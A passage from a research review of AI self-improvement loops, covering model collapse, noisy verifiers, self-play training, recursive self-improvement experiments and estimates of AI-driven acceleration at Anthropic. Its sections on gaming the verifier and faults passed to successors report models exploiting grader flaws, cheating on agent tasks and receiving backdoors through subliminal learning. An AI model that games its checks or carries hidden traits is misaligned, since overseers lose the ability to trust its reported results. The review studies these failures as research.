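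Another reply is to change the problems. A curriculum introduces harder problems as the model becomes ready for them, so that each group of attempts is more likely to include a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that this can take a model beyond what the original could do, and proposes testing whether the trained model can solve problems that the original failed to solve with the same large number of attempts. STaR's progress from short sums to longer ones fits this account. So does AlphaProof's training on variants, though that training used far more computation than search alone.

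AlphaProof's main training run is stronger evidence that a loop can extend a model's range, because the final version solved a larger share of problems than earlier versions could with far more search. Lean also rules out lucky guesses, which can distort pass@k. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If a model gets an AIME problem right in only one of 1,024 attempts, that answer may have been a guess.

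More recently, h1 proved eight open conjectures. The models had no published proofs of these conjectures to learn from, so the result shows that current models can find new proofs when they plan for long enough. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on much more than its own checked answers, so the result doesn't show how much training on those answers contributed.

The dispute over whether training adds new abilities depends partly on how many attempts a model is allowed. With unlimited attempts, a model that gives every possible answer some probability would eventually solve every problem, so no training could add an ability. For a self-improvement loop, the practical question is whether each round lets the model solve new problems within the number of attempts developers can run. By that measure, AlphaProof's range clearly grew, while the models in Yue and colleagues' study often became more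 reliable on problems they could already solve, without solving new ones.

### Tasks without a reliable verifier

Guo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 after each stage of its training, which gives some evidence of how far these gains extend to other tasks. The first stage in the table trained the model on a small set of conversational examples. The second added reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with rule-based checks. The third added examples of both reasoning and other tasks, and the last used reinforcement learning with a learned model of human preferences for general requests.

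| Test | Conversational examples | Reinforcement learning on checked tasks | More varied examples | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on checked tasks raised the mathematics score by 15 points and the programming score by six. Of the two scores for general requests, one rose by about six points and the other fell by about four. Large gains on general requests came only when the developers rewarded the model directly for its answers to them.

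Even those gains are hard to interpret, because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use other language models as judges. DeepSeek had also trained its preference model on 66,000 comparisons made by another of its models, using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The final model may have become more helpful, but it may also have learned to write answers that such judges rate highly.

For tasks such as writing, Guo and colleagues had no reliable reward and relied on examples that people had labeled, followed by brief reinforcement learning. They used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the preference model. More rollouts per hour would not have helped much, since these flaws limited how long the training could usefully run.

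Some tasks have a good verifier that is too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues did little such training on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was only modestly better at software engineering than DeepSeek's previous model. Faster tests, or tests that run while other training continues, could remove this bottleneck.

Mathematical research also involves work that Lean cannot check, such as inventing concepts and choosing questions. Hubert and colleagues point out that AlphaProof worked within a fixed library of concepts, and they leave open how a system might learn mathematical taste.

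## Experiments in which self-made training targets go wrong

In STaR and AlphaProof, an answer key or a proof checker decides which of the model's attempts become training targets. Without any selection, a model learns nothing on average from its own answers, just as with a verifier that gives every attempt the same score. Training on an answer y moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(y), which makes y more likely. Since the model gives y with probability p(y), the average movement is

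Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

The last step follows because the probabilities add up to 1. If a model is right 60% of the time and trains on a huge number of its own unselected answers, it will still be right 60% of the time, however quickly it produced them.

The balance fails if developers sample in a way that favors likely answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the sampling method squares these probabilities and rescales them. The common answer then makes up 69% of the training data. If the model learns those shares, the figure rises to 84% in the next round and 96% in the round after that, whether or not the answer is right.

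Selection can make a model's own answers useful as training targets. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on Branwen's website, notes that a person who picks one output out of 1,024 can add up to ten bits of information. Training on the best of several attempts also gives the model the results of extra computation. Whether this loop improves the model depends on how well the selection works.

### Model collapse

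Even fair sampling can lose rare answers. If an answer has a probability of one in 1,000 and the model trains on 1,000 samples, the answer has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it didn't appear, a successor that learned the samples exactly would never give it, so no later round could bring it back.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting decline "model collapse". They show that if each generation learns exactly the samples of the one before, the process ends with a model that gives the same answer every time. The chance of ending on a particular answer equals its original probability. A model that was right 60% of the time therefore has a 60% chance of ending up always right and a 40% chance of ending up always wrong, so the average accuracy over many runs stays at 60%.

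This happens more slowly with more samples. With M samples per round, the chance that two random answers differ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per round on average. It halves in about 69 rounds with 100 samples and in about 693 rounds with 1,000. If a system can produce answers ten times faster, its developers can use the speed to draw larger samples, which delays the loss of variety by many rounds, or to run shorter rounds, which makes the loss happen sooner.

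Shumailov and colleagues also trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token passage, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on that dataset and generated another. The models generated text by beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and ends with one to which the model assigns high probability. Beam search is a planner with no outside check, so more search mostly reinforces what was already likely under the model.

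Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled remarks on architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in an earlier version of this experiment, the models' average error rose, fell back and leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

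In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers add model-generated data to all the old data instead of replacing it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, starting from scratch in each generation. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, error rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset does not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement data grew at the same rate.

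A simpler case, in which each model fits a linear relationship to data generated by the previous model, shows why. If earlier data are also kept, the error added in round i is at most 1/i² of the first model's error, so the total error is never more than about 1.64 times the first model's.

| Generations | Replace all data | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
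| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | at most 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | at most 1.6 |
| Endless | no limit | no limit | at most 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. When the real data is kept, more rounds do little further harm, so a faster loop would not be much more dangerous in this respect. The result held less well for images, where models trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse as the data accumulated and lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so the "real" data in that experiment came from much stronger models than the ones being trained.

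Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off, one team called it collapse and another cited it as evidence that collapse had not happened. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions mostly require developers to throw away all their real data, which leading companies do not do, but that the loss of rare material is a genuine threat.

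*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays a model's decline unless each round adds new real data. However, *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that mixing in modest shares of synthetic data worked well, and that larger models tolerated more. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a ratio of human to synthetic data above which repeated training stays stable.

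Most of this work concerns text that nobody has checked. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines whether a verifier can make self-generated data useful without more real data, and cites experiments in which a verified subset did better than a full human-written dataset. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) adds that a model trained with a verifier no longer drifts toward its own habits but can drift toward the verifier's mistakes.

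### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers right, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 500 right ones and 475 wrong ones, so about half of the training targets are wrong. In general, if the model is right with probability p and the verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the wrong share of accepted answers is

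(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Model's success rate | Wrong targets if f = 1% | Wrong targets if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 16% | 49% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 98% |

Training on targets that are half wrong can still help. In the 5% example, if the model learns to give the accepted answers in the proportions in which they appear, its success rate rises from 5% to 51%. Later results depend on whether the verifier's mistakes are random, so that it could accept any wrong answer, or repeatable, so that it always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, such as a program that handles every case in the test suite but no others.

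| | Random mistakes | Repeatable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% right | 5% right |
| After 1 round | 51% | 51% |
| After 2 rounds | 95% | 51% |
| After 3 rounds | 99.8% | 51% |

If the verifier's mistakes are random, the share of wrong answers falls in every round because the verifier still rejects most of them. If it repeats the same mistakes, the first round removes every wrong answer it can detect. After that, it accepts every answer, so the measured success rate is 100% while the true rate stays at 51%.

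Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze the random case for GRPO, the training method used for DeepSeek-R1. They find that the direction of learning depends on

J = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

If J is positive, the model improves, and noise mainly slows the improvement. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. In their experiments with a small model that wrote Python programs, the change from improvement to decline occurred at zero, as predicted. Noise still reduced the model's performance after a fixed amount of training. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards and about 15 or 16 when J was 0.3.

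Another experiment in the survey reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. A faster planner helps in such cases because more attempts can make up for random noise, as in Chojecki's variance inequality.

However, more attempts do not make the verifier more accurate. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy, with a success rate of 50% per attempt, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.1%. The verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, and developers keep the first accepted answer to each problem. With one attempt per problem, 3% of the targets are wrong. With 1,000 attempts, 46% are wrong, because nearly every hard problem now has a target and 91% of those targets are wrong. If the mistakes are random, training on these targets would still raise the success rate on hard problems from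 0.1% to about 9%. If the mistakes are repeatable, the extra search mostly teaches the model to make them.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in programming. They let models try again until a solution passed a standard set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Accepted solutions from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. Their experiments did not include training, but they warn that datasets built this way would contain the same errors.

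### Models that set and grade their own problems

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the answer key and the supply of problems. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the Challenger to write questions that divide the Solver's answers. Its reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for repetitive questions.
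2. Have the Challenger write 8,000 questions and the Solver answer each one ten times.
3. Treat the most common answer as correct, and keep the question if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
4. Train the Solver to give that answer.

The table shows results for a model with four billion parameters, which averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training. Another AI model, Gemini, judged whether the Solver's chosen answers were right. The last two columns show results for a version in which a single model played both roles.

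| Round | Labels correct | Test score | Labels correct, single model | Test score, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. Label accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o on a separate sample, fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions were becoming harder, as intended. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but 47% of those from the third.

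Bad labels do not fully explain the decline. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, started getting worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving with only 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of model collapse, with less variety and stronger biases, also contributes.

Faster planning has mixed effects on a loop like this, because voting among more answers makes the model's most likely answer more likely to win. Suppose there are two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority is right 75% of the time with 11 votes and 98% with 101. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time with 11 votes and 2% with 101. More votes improve the labels on questions the model usually gets right and worsen them on questions it usually gets wrong.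 As the Challenger's questions become harder, the model usually gets a larger share of them wrong.

Longer training can also teach a model to make its answers agree even when they are wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for matching the majority of its own answers. After a period of improvement, the reward suddenly jumped while accuracy on new problems collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A model trained on science problems worked out the correct result in its reasoning, then gave the final answer 0. It did the same on an unrelated problem. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward. A faster planner would bring a model to this point sooner, and sampling more answers would not reveal the error, because they would all agree.

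Some models trained on self-made targets level off without collapsing. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for reasoning about images of the Earth's surface, improved from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and was then close to its limit. It continued to improve when researchers kept adding new queries, which suggests that it had levelled off because it had used up its data. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to search for information and answer questions they had generated. Both sizes of model improved in the second round, but the larger model's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360 in a later round.

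A small amount of outside checking can help a lot. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model that graded its own answers improved at first, then learned to get wrong answers approved. Including the true answer for 1% or 10% of the problems prevented the collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a training loop that checked the majority answer with a proof in Lean. The resulting model averaged 35.4 across nine tests, almost the same as the 35.6 from training with an answer key.

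### Gaming the verifier

A model can learn to exploit its verifier's mistakes without intending to cheat. If an attempt happens to trigger a mistake in the model's favor, training makes similar attempts more likely. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often the verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find a mistake and repeat it.

In a controlled test from the survey, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct verifier. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because correct answers brought more reward. However, the evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Chinese Qwen family, and few of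 the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

Leading models also exploit flawed graders after training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 such models working as agents with software tools, in which scripts graded the results. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter if developers train a successor on successful runs. Suppose an agent completes 5% of a set of hard tasks honestly and gets away with cheating on another 4%. About 44% of its apparent successes would be cheats. If it got away with cheating on 1%, the share would be 17%. These figures are illustrative, and a good verifier would catch some of the attempts. Cheats that get past the verifier are difficult to find afterward. NIST, the US standards agency, searched records of past tests for agents that had used information the test was not supposed to give them. People confirmed each case it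 reported, but NIST says its search may have missed others.

Faster planning makes gaming worse when it lets a model make more unusual attempts, because one of them may reveal a flaw. It can also weaken the remedy, which is to check some training steps with a trusted verifier. In the controlled tests, checking one step in ten only delayed the damage from some flaws, and preventing collapse from the worst flaws required checking every second step. If the rest of the loop became ten times faster and the trusted verifier did not, the verifier could check only every twentieth step instead.

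Developers can improve the grader along with the model. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) found that a model learned to game a fixed grader, and that training the grader as well greatly reduced the problem. Progress still leveled off after several rounds, apparently at the limit of what the grader could judge. Developers can also repair a grader's flaws directly. In the study of 13 leading models, stricter graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at their tasks.

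### Faults that pass to a successor

A successor can pick up cheating from a few bad examples. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which six models were trained on records of another model's work, and 1.2% of the records contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Removing the bad examples before training prevented the problem, but that requires a way to recognize them.

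A language model can pass a trait to another model through data that shows no visible sign of the trait. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes their main experiment. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, through a prompt or extra training, and had it produce data unrelated to owls, such as lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on a filtered version of this data, and the student came to prefer owls too. Similar transfers occurred through computer code and written reasoning, but not when the teacher and student came from different original models.

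Cloud and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that the teacher and student began with the same weights. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + δ, where the small change δ includes the preference for owls. On any input, their outputs differ by about Dδ, where D describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

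Δθ = ηDᵀDδ

where η is the step size. The part of this movement that points along δ is proportional to ‖Dδ‖², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. The calculation does not show that the movement will be large enough to change the student's behavior.

Later experiments support parts of this account and challenge others, showing that a different base model makes transfer less likely but does not rule it out. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass on preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between two families of open models, OLMo and Qwen. None of the six students became more than 1.3 percentage points more likely to name the intended animal, and several became less likely to name it. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026)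 varied the models' initial training and found that transfer does not require the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

Papers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect does not depend on such methods. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the form of the data also matters, because shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

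The effect goes beyond favorite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students picked up some of their teacher's ability to count letters, as well as a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a hidden trigger. The best student counted correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the untrained model, but no student matched its teacher.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared teachers that loved or hated owls or the color crimson. Students whose teachers loved owls named them as their favorite animal 9% of the time, compared with 0% for students whose teachers hated owls. For crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%. But both kinds of student came to represent unrelated images as closer to the owl or the color, so a test of stated preferences could miss part of what had changed.

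A judge can pass a trait to a student model even if the student writes all its own answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GRPO to train student models on a judge model's scores, and the students picked up the judge's preference in some of the 48 combinations tested. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges. They also detected no transfer when a judge with the same preference ran on a different model.

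Self-improvement loops often meet the conditions that favor such transfers. STaR, for example, restarts training from the same original model in every round. A verifier that checks only for correctness accepts a right answer whether or not it carries a trait, so a faster planner with the same verifier would not filter the trait out. Shorter rounds would also mean more transfers per year. Xie and Hu note that subliminal learning research covers a single transfer from teacher to student, and leave open whether traits survive several. The students in *Beyond Owls* showed traits less strongly than their teachers, which suggests that a trait might fade over successive rounds unless something in the loop rewarded it.

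## Evidence from AI systems that work on AI development

The systems described so far produced answers, games or plans, and people designed the method for training on them. STaR, for example, went through dozens of rounds without changing how it chose its examples. AI companies now have their models work on the training method too. This makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement, because the companies' staff, chips and budgets change over the same period.

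### A test for recursion

In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) set out the comparisons that would show whether a gain came from recursion. Their example is a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. If an engineer adds a corrected grasp to the training data and the arm does better, its behavior has improved. If the saved data also help another robot learn, they benefit later learning. To test a new rule for choosing which failed grasps to correct, engineers would train two identical robots with the same budget, one under the old rule and one under the new. If the robot trained under the new rule does better, the learning procedure has improved.

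In this example, the improver is whatever devises the new rule. For the process to be recursive, the lessons the improver kept from earlier repairs must help it both devise better rules later and revise itself.

Write J(I) for the average success rate of robots trained under the rules that improver I devises, tested on kinds of failure it has not seen. Let I₀ be the improver before any repairs, and I₁ the same improver with the lessons from those repairs. I₁ then revises itself twice, once using the lessons, which gives A, and once with the lessons withheld, which gives B. The two conditions are

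J(I₁) > J(I₀)

J(A) > J(I₁) and J(A) > J(B)

| Improver | Success rate of the robots it trains (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| I₀, before any repairs | 60% |
| I₁, with its lessons | 68% |
| B, I₁ revised without the lessons | 71% |
| A, I₁ revised with the lessons | 75% |

These figures meet both conditions. If B had also reached 75%, the second condition would have failed. The improver would still have produced a better version of itself, but what it had learned would have made no difference.

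Luo and colleagues find that robotics studies support the claims about behavior, later learning and procedures, but none has isolated a gain from recursion. Lessons are easy to withhold when the improver keeps them in notes or code, but harder to withhold when they are in a network's weights, where a loop of planning and training puts them.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, comes close to the strict definition of recursion. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and gives it records of its failures, and the agent rewrites part of its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive and may produce new versions in later rounds.

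The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent did not change, so the gain came from the tools and instructions around it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, and this version improved less than the full system. Luo and colleagues call this kind of comparison a fixed-improver control. Outperforming the control shows that revising the improver helped, but not which of the things it learned were responsible. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore better evidence of recursion than any loop with a fixed improvement procedure, though it falls short of the full test.

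A further difficulty is that the program being improved also makes the improvements. The archive records how well agents fix bugs, but a good bug-fixer may not be good at designing agents. A more direct test would give the first and last agents the same program to modify, with the same budget, and compare the results.

### A search over training data

Zhao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Gödel Forest*, applied a similar search to training data, so that the weights of a model changed as well. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 does the searching. It repeats these steps:

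1. Examine why earlier trained models failed.
2. Write a program that generates a new set of training examples.
3. Train a fresh copy of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on them.
4. Test the result on a small sample of tasks, and run the full test only if it does well.
5. Develop that approach further, or go back to an earlier one.

Several agents do this in parallel. Each posts short lessons to a shared board, such as advice to train only on the final turns of a conversation so that the model doesn't run on. The search is a form of planning in which testing each option takes a full training run. The small sample in step 4 has the same purpose as Samuel's pruning.

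Zhao and colleagues compared the group with a single agent on six benchmarks. Every search had a limit of 16 hours and $500 in training costs. The group scored 10.7 percentage points higher on average. The table shows results for four of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score, single agent | Score, group | Time and training cost, single agent | Time and training cost, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
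| SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 54% | 14.9 hours, $182 | 14.1 hours, $240 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 22% | 30% | 14.2 hours, $364 | 11.0 hours, $337 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 4% | 15% | 9.5 hours, $46 | 7.5 hours, $420 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5.6% | 18.0% | 8.9 hours, $157 | 15.5 hours, $295 |

Although the group and the single agent had the same limits, the group spent nine times as much on training on SWE-bench Pro, so its higher score there may partly reflect more attempts. The comparison is cleanest on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the group gained eight points with less time and slightly less money.

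Sharing lessons also raised agents' scores by 7 points compared with working in parallel without sharing. This comparison resembles the test for recursion, since one group has knowledge that the other lacks. But the isolated agents kept the lessons from their own searches, so the comparison measures the value of other agents' lessons. To meet the first condition, the same agents would have to do better on a new set of problems with their lessons than without them.

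The larger loop also stays open, because the Qwen models that come out of the search never take part in it and the weights of Claude Sonnet 5, which runs the search, never change. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the final scores come from the same tasks that guided the search. Some of the gain may therefore come from data that suit those particular tasks.

### Claude as a researcher

*When AI builds itself* describes a test that Anthropic runs on each of its new models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

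This is a planning task with a good verifier. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The result shows how much such a search can speed up code when each attempt is quick and judged by its running time. It doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its main models 52 times faster, since engineers have presumably already made many of the same improvements to the code that trains them.

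A second experiment left more to the agents. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and they proposed and ran all the experiments themselves. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week.

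The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. That is roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people put in when working full time for a week. However, the agents could work in parallel, which few human teams can do so cheaply. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposals better 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview, about five months later, 64% of the time.

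Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which gave any sensible alternative an advantage, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because all the models faced the same moments. But a Claude model did the judging, and newer models may have learned to propose steps that such a judge prefers.

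### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

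Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic says the eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The new code may be longer than it needs to be, and some of it covers work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would hardly have assigned an engineer to them for that long.

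Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated what an eightfold increase in code would imply for research productivity. Assuming the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's productivity under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him.

A simple calculation shows how such an estimate works and where it is weak. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, so that

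output ∝ √(code × other work)

If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, the factor drops to 2. If code has a weight of a quarter in the formula instead of a half, eight times as much good code gives 1.7 times the output.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on the strongest reading of the median answer, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The essay calls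 this very unlikely.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR randomized trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than current ones, but the mistake was in the programmers' self-assessment. In May, METR (2026) cited such findings in its review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

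### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

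Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind that judgment. They come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Measure | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
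| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Figures that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and it thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. If progress is actually 1.1 times as fast, AI would account for less than 0.1 at the same share.

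Readers can check little of this. The public has METR's conclusion and one benchmark index, but METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

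The benchmark index is also limited because many of its tests have clear right answers, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on a growing number of them. The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

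Combined figures for several companies can also be misleading. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from revenue. The total revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would accelerate as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

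### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of speed-up, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must plausibly be the cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk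 from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. A company about to sell shares benefits from reporting rapid progress, but if it has a safety threshold at two, it may also prefer to report a figure just below that.

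### How much faster the researchers must be

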